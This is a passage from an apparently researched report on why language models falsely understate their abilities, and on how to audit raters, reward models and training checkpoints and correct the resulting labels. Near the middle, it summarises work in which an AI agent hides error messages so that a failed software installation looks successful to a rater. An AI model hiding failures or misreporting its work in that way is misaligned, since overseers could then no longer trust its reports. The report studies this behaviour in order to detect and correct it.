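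Models' overconfidence about programming doesn't rule out raters' misconceptions as a cause of false modesty in other areas. Raters might doubt models' arithmetic but trust their code, or their preference for confident wording might outweigh their doubts. Automatic tests also supply much of the feedback on programming, so raters' beliefs may matter less there. A weakness of this explanation is that it can fit almost any pattern of modesty and overconfidence unless raters' beliefs are measured separately.

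### Telling the causes apart

The evidence rules out a simple habit of modesty that affects everything models say about themselves. GPT-4o overestimated itself on programming but not on financial facts, and Qwen models deny having experience but exaggerate their knowledge. Refusal training may explain denials about bombs or tear gas, but it probably doesn't explain GPT-5's denials about harmless economic figures.

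Old pretraining text and a generic picture of assistants are much harder to tell apart as explanations. Both predict that Fable 5.2 will underestimate itself, and a generic picture learned from the web will usually be outdated. Variengien's results fit either one. They fit rater misconceptions less naturally, because raters would have to give a small model and the strongest model in the same family the same idea of their overall ability. That could happen if a developer reuses the same preference data for both.

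Company policy and rater misconceptions are the hardest two causes to tell apart. FinDendro, DenialBench and Variengien's experiments examine finished models, which mix the effects of every training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares versions of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 from successive stages, including an OLMo 3 model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without any example answers. Comparing self-descriptions across versions like these could show when a denial first appears. But if it appeared during training on preference pairs, that wouldn't identify the cause, because a rater who wrongly believes that a model can't multiply and a rater instructed to prefer modest answers would have left the same label.

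## How to detect the effect of rater misconceptions

To find out why raters prefer responses that deny an ability, a developer needs to know how well the model does the task and how well the raters think it does. Preference data doesn't include either, and the usual quality checks don't collect them. Most of these checks measure whether raters agree with one another, so they can't detect a mistake that the raters share.

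### What the usual checks miss

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful effort by the chip maker Nvidia to collect ratings. More than 6,400 raters compared about 40,000 pairs of answers, with three to five raters per pair. For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those three differed widely. Agreement among the remaining ratings was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

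Filtering probably explains part of that high figure. For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness after similar filtering, which also removed raters who often disagreed with the others. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) calculated 0.389 for the same dataset, though it measured agreement about which answer was better rather than how helpful each one was.

Filtering like this can hide a shared mistake completely. Suppose again that seven in ten raters believe a model can't multiply, and so raters choose the denial 66 percent of the time. If five raters judge each pair and can only pick a winner, at least three must agree, and the filter keeps only their votes. Every pair then looks unanimous, and the denial wins 78 percent of them.

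HelpSteer3's raters could search the internet but could not use language models. This rule kept them from handing their work to a chatbot, but also from testing whether one could solve a multiplication problem.

Other checks test whether a rater is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, rewording them, changing their order and comparing answers to related questions. These checks would catch the rater in their data who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. But a rater who always believes models can't multiply would pass all four. The researchers acknowledge a similar limit for raters who misread a criterion the same way every time.

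Developers can also compare raters' answers with an answer key, but the key may contain the same mistake. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI chose raters who agreed with its researchers' judgements. Raters who shared any mistaken belief the researchers held would therefore have been more likely to be chosen.

*HonestLLM* (Gao, Wu et al., 2024) introduced HoneSet, a set of 930 questions meant to be beyond language models, to test whether a model admits its limits. One question asks for the most-watched films on Netflix. A model passes if it says that it can't get live information or states when its knowledge ends, so an assistant that looked up the list would fail. This grading rule is right for models without tools, to which Gao and colleagues restricted HoneSet, but wrong for an assistant that can search. The paper also says that a model asked for e¹⁰ should warn that it may well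 make an error. A tester could check whether that warning is accurate for a particular model by asking it a few hundred similar questions.

According to *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026), the unanswerable questions in most honesty datasets are selected based on what people find difficult or impossible, without considering what a particular model knows.

### An audit of raters

The following audit is an original proposal. It combines parts of published studies, but no known study has carried out the whole of it.

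1. Test the model on about 40 tasks, under the conditions in which people use it. Include tasks that raters probably doubt it can do, tasks they probably trust it with, and tasks it usually fails.
2. For each task, write an accurate self-description, an understated one and an overstated one, with the same length and tone.
3. Ask raters how often they think the model succeeds at each task.
4. Show the raters two of the three descriptions at a time, in random order, and ask which is better under the normal grading instructions.

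The simplest way to match the descriptions is to change only a number. For a task that the model gets right 70 percent of the time, the descriptions could be "I get about 50 percent of these right" and the same sentence with 70 or 90 percent. The two false versions should be equally far from the truth, because raters may notice a large error more easily than a small one. Tasks with middling success rates leave room for a 20-point error in either direction, but a 90 percent rate can't be overstated by that much.

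Assistants rarely quote percentages, so the audit also needs descriptions in ordinary words, which are harder to match. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise hedging even in correct answers, so a single "I think" could distort the result. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* offers a useful technique, in which a language model rewrote each answer to add one feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both.

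The third step is hard to time. Asking about beliefs just before the comparisons might remind raters of their doubts, and asking afterwards might lead them to justify their choices. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) surveyed people's attitudes to AI and, a week later, invited them to a seemingly unrelated task, checking figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. The delay reduced participation. Only 1,230 of the 3,187 people who completed the survey did the task, and the researchers had to recruit others, whose attitudes they had not measured, to reach 2,784.

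People with a low opinion of AI caught more of the wrong figures but also rejected more of the right ones. They were more accurate overall, but suspicious people had an advantage because four of the seven figures that counted towards the result were wrong. The study supports the premise that opinions of AI affect how people judge its work, but it shows only a correlation.

The audit works better if it asks raters to estimate the model's accuracy on each task as a percentage, because the tester can compare that directly with the model's score. Their general attitude to AI is too vague, since someone can like AI and still doubt that it can multiply. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the accuracy of an AI that judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Their average estimate was 67.6 percent, and its actual accuracy was 76.2 percent. The estimates had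 a standard deviation of about 21 points, so many people must have overestimated its accuracy even though the average was too low.

Raters' written explanations can also help reveal misconceptions. One participant in the study by Vafa and colleagues wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". HelpSteer3's raters had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. A developer with similar explanations could search them for remarks about what AI can't do before paying for an audit.

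### Reading the choices

Let U be the share of raters who choose the understated description over the accurate one, and O the share who choose the overstated description over the accurate one. Then

tilt = U − O

If well-informed raters choose the wrong description by accident 20 percent of the time, U and O are both 20 percent and the tilt is zero. Now suppose 70 percent of raters underestimate the model, the rest are well informed, and all of them choose the description closer to their own belief 90 percent of the time. U is then 66 percent and O is 10 percent, so the tilt is 56 points.

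Raters might like modest answers in general, so a positive tilt alone doesn't show a misconception. Comparing the tilt between tasks distinguishes these two explanations.

| What influences the choices | Tilt where raters underestimate the model | Tilt where their estimates are right |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | none | none |
| Misconception | towards understatement | none |
| General liking for modesty | towards understatement | towards understatement |
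| General liking for impressive claims | towards overstatement | towards overstatement |

Real raters may combine several of these. For example, a liking for impressive claims could cancel the effect of a misconception about multiplication, leaving no tilt on multiplication but a tilt towards overstatement on everything else. The difference between the two columns would still reveal the misconception.

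Raters can also disagree about how well a model does the same task. If a misconception makes them prefer understatement, those who give the lowest estimates for multiplication should choose the understated description most often. This comparison holds the task and the wording constant, but a dislike of AI might lead some raters both to give low estimates and to choose that description.

### How many judgements are enough?

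Suppose raters really choose the understated description with probability p. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this from an even split, using the usual 5 percent significance level, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

independent judgements. For a 66 percent preference, n is about 75. For a 55 percent preference it is about 780, so a small audit could easily miss a weak effect.

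Seventy-five judgements are independent only if they come from 75 raters. If each rater judges m items, the tester must multiply the total by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike one rater's answers are. Beck and colleagues planned their study with a design effect of 1.25, which would raise 75 judgements to 94. A strong belief about one skill would make a rater's answers much more alike than that. In the example with seven mistaken raters in ten, ρ is about 0.6 if each rater keeps the same belief throughout. With ten multiplication items per rater, the design effect is 6.4, and the audit needs 480 judgements from 48 raters. Asking each rater ten questions instead of one therefore reduces the number of raters by only about a third.

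A tester who uses a single AI rater would have to vary the tasks and wording, because asking it the same question 75 times would not produce 75 independent judgements. The result would apply only to that rater.

Testing each of 40 tasks separately at the 5 percent level would produce about two apparent effects even if none existed. It is safer to use raters' estimates to separate the tasks where they underestimate the model from the rest, before looking at any preferences, and then compare the two groups.

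### Showing some raters the test results

The tester can find out whether raters' beliefs cause their preference for understatement by changing those beliefs. The tester would show the model's test results to only a random half of the raters before they grade. If seeing the results lowered the share of judgements favouring understatement from 66 percent to 50 percent, the tester would need about 150 independent judgements from each half to detect the change.

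The driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues is the closest precedent, but its videos made the car look either good or bad. For real training, the researchers recommend showing raters a representative sample of the model's current behaviour, because hiding its failures would manipulate them. In the audit, raters could see the overall score and ten answers drawn at random, including any wrong ones.

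A few examples without a score might not change raters' beliefs. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI suggestions either all right or all wrong, with no clear effect on how people judged the next seven. The participants may already have had firm opinions, or they may have checked each figure separately. The audit should therefore ask raters for their estimates again after they see the results. If their estimates haven't changed, an unchanged tilt in their ratings isn't evidence about whether beliefs matter.

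If the estimates rise and the tilt shrinks, the original beliefs probably caused at least part of the tilt. But raters who have just read "70 out of 100" might pick the description containing 70 without thinking about the model's ability. Using the descriptions in ordinary words would reduce this risk. If the estimates rise but the tilt stays the same, raters have some other reason for preferring understatement, such as their instructions.

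The results would apply to the raters who took part. The people who labelled last year's data may have held different beliefs about an earlier model, and those beliefs may have been correct.

### Scoring the descriptions with the reward model

Raters' preference for understated descriptions affects the policy only if the reward model learns it. The developer can score the same three descriptions with the reward model and count how often the understated one scores higher than the accurate one. The size of the difference matters too. A 66 percent preference among raters corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.66. A difference of 1.5 corresponds to an 82 percent preference, so it would mean that the reward model had exaggerated the raters' preference.

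*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used this kind of test for five other biases, including length and vagueness. It collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per bias, and compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three AI evaluators. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 percent of cases. The biased features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with the reward models', so a reward model can favour something that people slightly dislike.

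Because that study treats the human majority as correct, it would miss a misconception that people and reward models share. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has the same limitation. It samples 50 pairs for each reward model and looks for biases only where the reward model disagrees with people. The proposed audit replaces the majority's opinion with the model's test score.

The reward model might have been biased before it was trained on raters' comparisons, because it starts as a language model whose training text may have given it the idea that AI can't multiply. Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were trained the same way from different language models, so researchers can compare them to see how much a bias depends on the starting model. A developer could also train two reward models from the same starting model, one with the raters' comparisons about abilities and one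 without.

Developers who use DPO have no separate reward model, but they can calculate the reward that the policy implies for each description, up to a constant that cancels out in comparisons:

implied reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

Even an accurate measurement of the reward model's bias toward denials can't predict how much the policy will change. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that reward models can get identical results on a fixed audit set while their effect on the trained policy changes from good to bad, depending on the starting policy. For example, with a KL penalty of 0.1, a reward difference of 0.66 makes an occasional denial the usual reply, but a denial that starts with a probability of one in a million would stay below one in a thousand.

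### Comparing versions of the model

The remaining check compares checkpoints of the policy saved before and after preference training, measuring both the claimed and actual performance of each. Suppose that on tasks raters doubt the model can do, its claimed score falls from 75 to 60 percent while its actual score rises from 70 to 75 percent. The gap, actual score minus claimed score, has moved from −5 to +15 points, a change of 20. If the gap has changed by only 3 points on tasks raters trust the model to do, the additional change on doubted tasks is 17 points.

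Detecting the effect requires measuring both a model's ability and its claims about that ability, because training can change either. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a version of OLMo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, and the model's accuracy on a recall test fell from 59 to 51 percent. A drop like this could make an overly modest claim accurate even if the claim stayed the same.

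Counting denials is a poor way to measure the gap. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that the DPO-trained version of another OLMo 3 model refused more questions than the version before it, but also made more factual claims that the evidence supported.

The wording of the question can also change the result. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models directly about their conduct, the models nearly always denied misbehaving on two of the tests. Asking which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation between answers and conduct from almost zero to 0.22. A checkpoint test should therefore ask for a percentage, a yes-or-no answer, and a choice between two tasks. If only the yes-or-no answers become more modest, the model may have learned a stock phrase or a stricter standard for saying yes.

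Comparing training checkpoints can show when a change happened more easily than why it happened. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that OLMo 3 32B began to respond differently to its own writing after supervised fine-tuning, and that DPO extended the effect to more formats. A similar pattern in self-descriptions would suggest that preference training strengthened an existing habit. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* notes that comparing released versions cannot isolate the effect of one training objective, since several things may change between versions.

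Retraining can isolate a cause, as in the relabelling experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. To test for rater misconceptions, a developer could train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint on the same pairs, changing only the labels on self-descriptions. One copy would get the raters' labels and the other labels based on test results. If only the first became falsely modest, the raters' labels would be responsible. The developer would still need the survey and the test results to learn why the raters chose those labels.

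### What each cause would look like

Together, the checks give each explanation for false modesty a different pattern.

| Cause | Raters' choices | Effect of showing raters the results | Reward model | Model versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater misconceptions | Tilt towards understatement on doubted skills | Tilt shrinks | Same tilt | Gap grows during preference training, mostly on doubted skills |
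| Old pretraining text | No tilt needed | None needed | May tilt if it learned from similar text | Gap appears before preference training |
| Generic picture of AI assistants | No tilt needed | None needed | No particular tilt | Claims stay similar as ability rises |
| Refusal training | No tilt on harmless tasks | None needed | Favours denials near refused subjects | Gap appears with refusal training, near those subjects |
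| Developer's policy | Tilt where the instructions call for modesty | Tilt remains | Tilt if the policy reached the raters | Gap appears whenever the policy enters training |

"No tilt needed" means the cause could produce false modesty even if raters graded perfectly. Raters might still show a tilt, since they may have read the same outdated articles as the model. In that case, the retraining experiment would measure how much their labels added to the false modesty. When the suspected cause is old text, the earliest useful measurement usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, because a base model has no settled way of describing itself. A gap found then could also come from the example answers used in fine-tuning, so the developer would have to search those answers for denials.

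Heavy penalties for wrong answers can also teach a model to say "I don't know" too often. If they were the cause, the audit of raters would find no misconceptions, but the comparison of model versions would show a growing gap on questions where the model was only moderately sure.

When a developer's policy and a misconception would produce the same labels, only the raters' estimates of the model's ability can show which is responsible. Raters who are following a policy might estimate that the model gets 90 percent of its multiplications right and still choose the response that denies it can multiply. Raters with a misconception would give a low estimate. The estimates no longer separate the two causes if the guidelines say that language models are bad at arithmetic, because raters may believe what they read. The developer would then need to give a random half of the raters guidelines without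 that sentence and see whether both their estimates and their choices differ from those of the other half.

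## How to correct the grades or replace them

A developer who finds that raters reject true claims can try to get better judgements from them or use test results instead. Tests are more reliable, but they don't exist for everything a model says about itself. No known study has tried either remedy on self-descriptions that raters had wrongly marked down, so the evidence comes from other tasks, such as judging a simulated car or naming state capitals.

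### Telling raters what the model can do

The simplest remedy is to correct raters' beliefs before they grade. Dandekar and colleagues, whose videos changed how people graded a self-driving car, suggest two ways to do this. A developer can tell raters about the system's known limits and likely strengths, which works only if the raters know enough to understand the information. Or the developer can collect preferences in rounds and show raters new examples of the current model's work before each round. This takes little effort, since the developer only has to run the model, and it keeps raters' beliefs up to date during training.

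The examples shown to raters have to be representative. If a developer worried about false modesty showed them ten correct multiplications and no mistakes, raters would start to accept claims like "I never get these wrong", and the model would learn to overclaim.

Even a random sample of a model's answers can mislead raters. If a model gets 90 percent of multiplication problems right and each rater sees ten random answers, about 35 percent of raters will see no mistakes and 7 percent will see three or more. Vafa and colleagues found that mistakes change people's minds more often than successes do, so raters might still underestimate the model on average. Showing the model's score on a large test next to the examples should reduce both problems.

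Raters also need to know which version of the model to judge. Even well-informed raters can leave the finished model falsely modest if they grade its descriptions of a skill before training improves that skill. The developer can avoid this by waiting to collect grades on self-descriptions until that training is over.

The effect of a briefing is uncertain. In the driving experiment, neither video made a significant difference compared with no video. An honest briefing is a milder intervention than a crash, and raters may have firmer opinions about chatbots than about an unfamiliar car.

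### Crediting the behaviour the rater believed in

Informing raters cannot correct grades that a developer has already collected. For these, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose working out what the rater believed the AI had done and assigning the grade to that behaviour. For example, the raters' praise for the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp its object is evidence that they like grasping, so the developer can reward real grasping.

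The method describes behaviour by its features, such as being accurate or overclaiming. Let R be how much the rater values a feature, ε how strongly the rater believes the feature is present, and λ how strongly it is really present. Then

grade = sum of ε × R over all features

true value = sum of λ × R over all features

The developer knows the grades and the beliefs, solves the first equation for R, and uses the result in the second.

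A rater who wrongly thinks the model can't multiply gives "I usually get these right" a grade of −1, because it looks like overclaiming, and "I can't do these" a grade of +1, because it looks accurate. Ordinary training would reward the denial. Once we account for the rater's belief, the same grades show that the rater values accuracy at +1 and overclaiming at −1. "I usually get these right" is accurate, so its true value is +1.

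The denial is harder to score because it is an understatement. The rater never believed they were grading an understatement, so the developer can't tell from these grades how much the rater would dislike one. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what the grades leave undetermined. They prove that it disappears if the rater's beliefs about the graded examples, taken together, cover every combination of features that can occur. Here the developer could get the missing information by asking the same rater to grade a denial that the rater knows is false, such as a model's statement that it can't write an email.

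This work builds on *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which studied raters who see only part of what an AI agent does. In its examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads a log. The agent can hide error messages so that a failed installation looks successful. It can also switch on a long, tedious log so that a sceptical rater doesn't mistake a quiet success for a skipped step. Lang, Foote and colleagues call the second behaviour overjustification. A model with sceptical raters might similarly learn to support every claim about its abilities with evidence the user doesn't need, which would be a different result of the same misconception.

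Lang and colleagues prove that if the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly, only the ambiguity and an unimportant constant remain unknown. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. They tried the method on four toy cases with a simulated rater. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three cases. They attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the grades there fit more than one set of values.

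Neither paper tested the method on a language model. The main obstacle is that the developer must know which features the rater believed were present in each graded example, and preference pairs do not record this. Lang and Forré suggest that a capable language model could infer these beliefs if prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. They also suggest using an earlier version of the model, which might miss the same things as the rater. They describe both ideas as preliminary.

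Self-descriptions may be an easier case than most, because the relevant belief is a single number, the rater's estimate of the model's success rate. The developer needs to collect this estimate from each rater, as in the audit, to distinguish a misconception about the model from a preference for modest answers.

The developer also needs to test the model to find out whether the claim is true. With the test results, the developer could label the claim correctly without modeling the rater's beliefs. The method does add information about raters' values, such as how much worse they consider overclaiming than understating.

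### Choosing the answer that is more popular than expected

A majority vote fails when most raters share a misconception, but a well-informed minority may know that most people disagree with them. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that uses this knowledge. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

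One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be outnumbered. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than predicted, so the method chose "no".

Now suppose 70 percent of raters say that a model cannot multiply four-digit numbers, and they expect 90 percent of raters to say the same. The other 30 percent say that it can, but expect 80 percent to say that it cannot. The average prediction for "cannot" is

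0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87

"Cannot" gets 70 percent of the votes when raters predicted 87. "Can" gets 30 percent when they predicted 13, so "can" wins.

To see why this should work, imagine that 95 percent of raters would say "cannot" if the model couldn't multiply, and 70 percent would say so if it could, because some people would have noticed. Raters know roughly how the votes would split in each case but not which case is real, so they predict a share between 70 and 95 percent. The model can in fact multiply, so the actual share is 70 percent, which is lower than they predicted.

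The proof for questions with two possible answers assumes that people reason correctly from their evidence and know how the votes would split if each answer were true. It also assumes that each person's evidence is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed, and that there are very many voters, at least some of whom choose the wrong answer.

Raters who work alone may know little about one another's opinions. Suppose 70 percent say "cannot" and expect 65 percent of raters to agree, while the other 30 percent expect 60 percent to say "cannot". The average prediction is 63.5 percent, so "cannot" gets more votes than predicted and wins. The opposite mistake can happen if 15 percent of raters wrongly think that the model can multiply forty-digit numbers without tools, but raters on average expect only 5 percent to think so. "Can" then wins, and the model learns to overclaim.

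Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge, where the predictions were mostly close to an even split and so provided little useful information.

The results for artworks resemble the multiplication example. People know that expensive works are rare, so a majority seldom calls any particular work expensive. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to label a work expensive from 50 to about 25 percent. Natarajan and colleagues' correction for known error rates gave a similar cut-off, 22 percent, for claims about multiplication, but the developer needed test results to calculate it.

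To use the rule, a developer would have to ask raters whether the model can do a task, since a choice between two answers also reflects their taste in wording. The developer could ask once per skill and use the result to label every preference pair about that skill. But the rule relies on a minority of raters being right, so it fails if every rater has the misconception. A developer who can test the model on the task should trust the test result over the raters' answers.

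### Writing self-descriptions from test results

Developers were already using a model's own results to teach it what it knows in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta produced examples of Llama 3 declining to answer:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
2. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times.
3. Have Llama 3 mark each answer for correctness, using the passage as a reference, and for how informative it is.
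4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use in training.

This avoids the mistake Goldberg warned about, in which an example reply says "I don't know" to a question the model can answer. The refusals depend on what the model got wrong, so no rater has to guess what a language model could know.

The same approach should work for skills. A developer could give the model 500 multiplication problems, have a program mark them, and use the score to write a training example such as "I get about nine in ten of these right." The examples need to include claims of ability as well as denials. In Schulman's account of ChatGPT, training on a few true denials led the model to deny many other abilities, so a training set made up only of denials could teach a model to deny abilities it has.

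Marking is less reliable when no program can do it. If Llama 3 marks the answers and misreads a passage, it may mark a correct answer wrong every time, and repeated sampling won't reveal the mistake. The examples also go out of date when later training improves the skill or the developer adds a tool, so the developer has to repeat the tests and rewrite the examples.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

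Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating its chances correctly. RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, is a method from 2025 in which the model gives an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

If the model's real chance of being right is p, the second term subtracts an average of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only (q − p)² depends on the stated confidence q, and it is zero when q equals p. The following table applies the formula to the model that gets 90 percent of its products right.

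| Stated confidence | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.180 |
| 90% | 0.090 |
| 99% | 0.098 |

The model does best by saying 90 percent. Its score doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, and an understatement lowers it as much as an overstatement of the same size. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that a related reward, for accurate self-assessment, consistently improved how well a range of models expressed their uncertainty.

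*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A model that gets 70 percent of a mixed test right and always states 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, and it may still be falsely modest about its best skills.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on topics left out of the training.

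How well the models learned to predict their own accuracy depended on how similar the new questions were to the training questions. In arithmetic, where the questions were very similar, one Qwen model's predictions correlated with its accuracy at 0.99. In medicine, the same model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with accuracy but 0.94 with consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well in that subject, but when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine, their predictions followed consistency more closely.

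Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy because a model that is good at a subject usually picks the right answer consistently. But it fails when the model picks the same wrong answer every time. The Qwen model's predicted accuracy was far too high on many medical questions that the model almost always got wrong.

These results suggest that a developer who trains a model on its multiplication scores can expect accurate confidence for multiplication and similar arithmetic. For distant skills, the remaining errors may lean towards overclaiming, since a model that performs a skill well is usually consistent at it. The study is limited because the models answered without reasoning first. The trained predictions also came from a component that read the models' activations, so they do not show what the models would tell a user.

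Training on results also does little to teach a model its relative strengths. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) trained vision-language models to predict their own accuracy, then asked which of two unfamiliar kinds of task they would do better on. The models were right for 48 to 68 percent of the pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Choosing the task on which other models had higher average accuracy was right for at least 94 percent. If a developer hasn't tested a skill, other models' scores may be a better guide than the model's own forecast, though they would understate the ability of a model that is much stronger than the rest.

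OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions aims to get honest reports from a model even when its main answer was dishonest. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer. In principle, a model that has learned to please raters by denying that it can multiply could admit in the report that it can.

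But a confession can reveal only what the model has information about. If the model has learned a false account of its abilities, it may repeat the denial in its confession. The grader also has to know what the model can do, because a grader who thinks the model can't multiply would mark an admission that it can as dishonest. Confessions are therefore better suited to detecting when a model has broken instructions than to correcting its mistaken beliefs about its skills.

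### Whether AI raters help

A developer can easily inform an AI rater by putting the model's test results in the rater's prompt. Yin and colleagues found that models could accurately repeat performance figures they were given, so an AI rater given "450 out of 500" should be able to compare that score with a claim about the model's ability.

Without such figures, an AI rater has to rely on what it learned in training, including old text about weaker models. Variengien found that recent models underestimated their own overall ability. If they judge other models the same way, they will reject accurate claims of ability, and more consistently than people would.

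Using several AI raters helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) concludes that a panel of nine AI judges is worth only about two independent votes, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. By the design-effect formula used to plan the audit of raters, that implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. At that correlation, 100 judges would be worth about 2.3 votes.

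The surprisingly popular rule doesn't easily solve this problem either. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted it to groups of language models, using the models' past answers to estimate how each would expect the others to answer. They proved that the correct answer's lead is, on average, no larger under this rule than under majority voting. They attribute this to capable models having less shared bias than human crowds, which leaves less for the rule to correct. A reversed version of the rule did beat majority voting in their tests.

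That explanation may not hold for questions about what AI can do, because the models have learned from much of the same text. Ai and colleagues also assume that every model is at least as accurate as guessing across a whole set of questions. Models could meet that assumption and still get most questions about AI abilities wrong.

AI judges can be good at spotting a correct answer that most other answers contradict. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) found that combining judges' rankings with vote counts recovered correct answers that were in the minority among eight candidates. But when most candidates were correct, letting the judge choose lowered accuracy by 3.22 percentage points.

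The judges did well partly because they could examine what the answers said. But a judge can't tell whether a claim such as "I can multiply four-digit numbers" is true just by reading it. An AI rater with access to the model could give it 50 problems, count the correct products, and base the grade on the result.

### Replacing modesty with boasting

Rewarding models simply for claiming abilities would push many of them further toward overconfidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models are mostly overconfident when asked to state their confidence in words. It also notes that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less calibrated, possibly because reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

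Suppose a model succeeds 90 percent of the time at 60 skills and 40 percent of the time at 40 others, but raters doubt that it has any of them. If they always prefer denials, they would teach the model to falsely deny having 60 skills. Reversing all their labels would instead teach it to falsely claim the other 40, reducing the number of errors from 60 to 40.

But users could be worse off. Suppose a correct result is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one −4, as in the earlier multiplication example. The user loses 0.5 from each false denial, which discourages them from using a skill the model has, and 2 from each false claim, which leads them to rely on a model that fails 60 percent of the time. With one task per skill, the total loss rises from 30 to 80. Labels therefore need to be corrected skill by skill, so robust DPO, which uses a single error rate for all the data, is unsuitable.

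Overclaiming can do more harm than underclaiming, but penalising it more heavily would teach false modesty again. Suppose a developer penalises each percentage point of overstatement four times as heavily as a point of understatement. A model that is unsure of its success rate then does best by giving a figure it has an 80 percent chance of exceeding. It makes more sense to reward the most accurate figure and put the caution in the advice, as in "I get about nine in ten right, so check anything important."

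### What to reward when there is no test

If a test is possible but nobody has run it on the model, raters can reward an answer that gives the closest known result and says what remains untested, such as "I get about 90 percent of four-digit products right, but I have no results for six-digit ones." The developer should supply the figure, because the model may invent one if asked. The answer can also suggest that the user try a few problems whose solutions they already know.

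Other skills are hard to score because people disagree about what counts as success. A developer who wants to know whether a model can write a good eulogy can ask experienced writers to judge a random sample of its work without telling them who wrote it. These raters would still give opinions, but about work they can read rather than about what language models can do. A self-description based on their verdict should make clear whose judgement it reflects.

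For claims about experience, a developer has no basis for rewarding either "I feel sadness" or "I feel nothing" as accurate, and the surprisingly popular rule doesn't help. Prelec and colleagues intend it for both factual questions and questions nobody can verify, but it can only find the answer best supported by the evidence people have, and raters have no reliable evidence about whether a model feels sadness.

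A reasonable choice is to reward a model for saying that nobody knows how to check whether it has feelings, and to grade its claims about skills separately. "I don't know whether I feel sadness, but I can usually recognise it in a message" is a better answer than denying both, provided that tests show the model can usually recognise sadness.

Leaving questions about experience out of the preference data would not guarantee a neutral result. OLMo learned to answer "no" by default when asked about injected thoughts, and it learned this from preference pairs on ordinary subjects. Rewarding one kind of self-report can also change others, so the developer should afterwards retest related skills, such as recognising emotions in text, and check whether the model's claims about those skills still match its scores.
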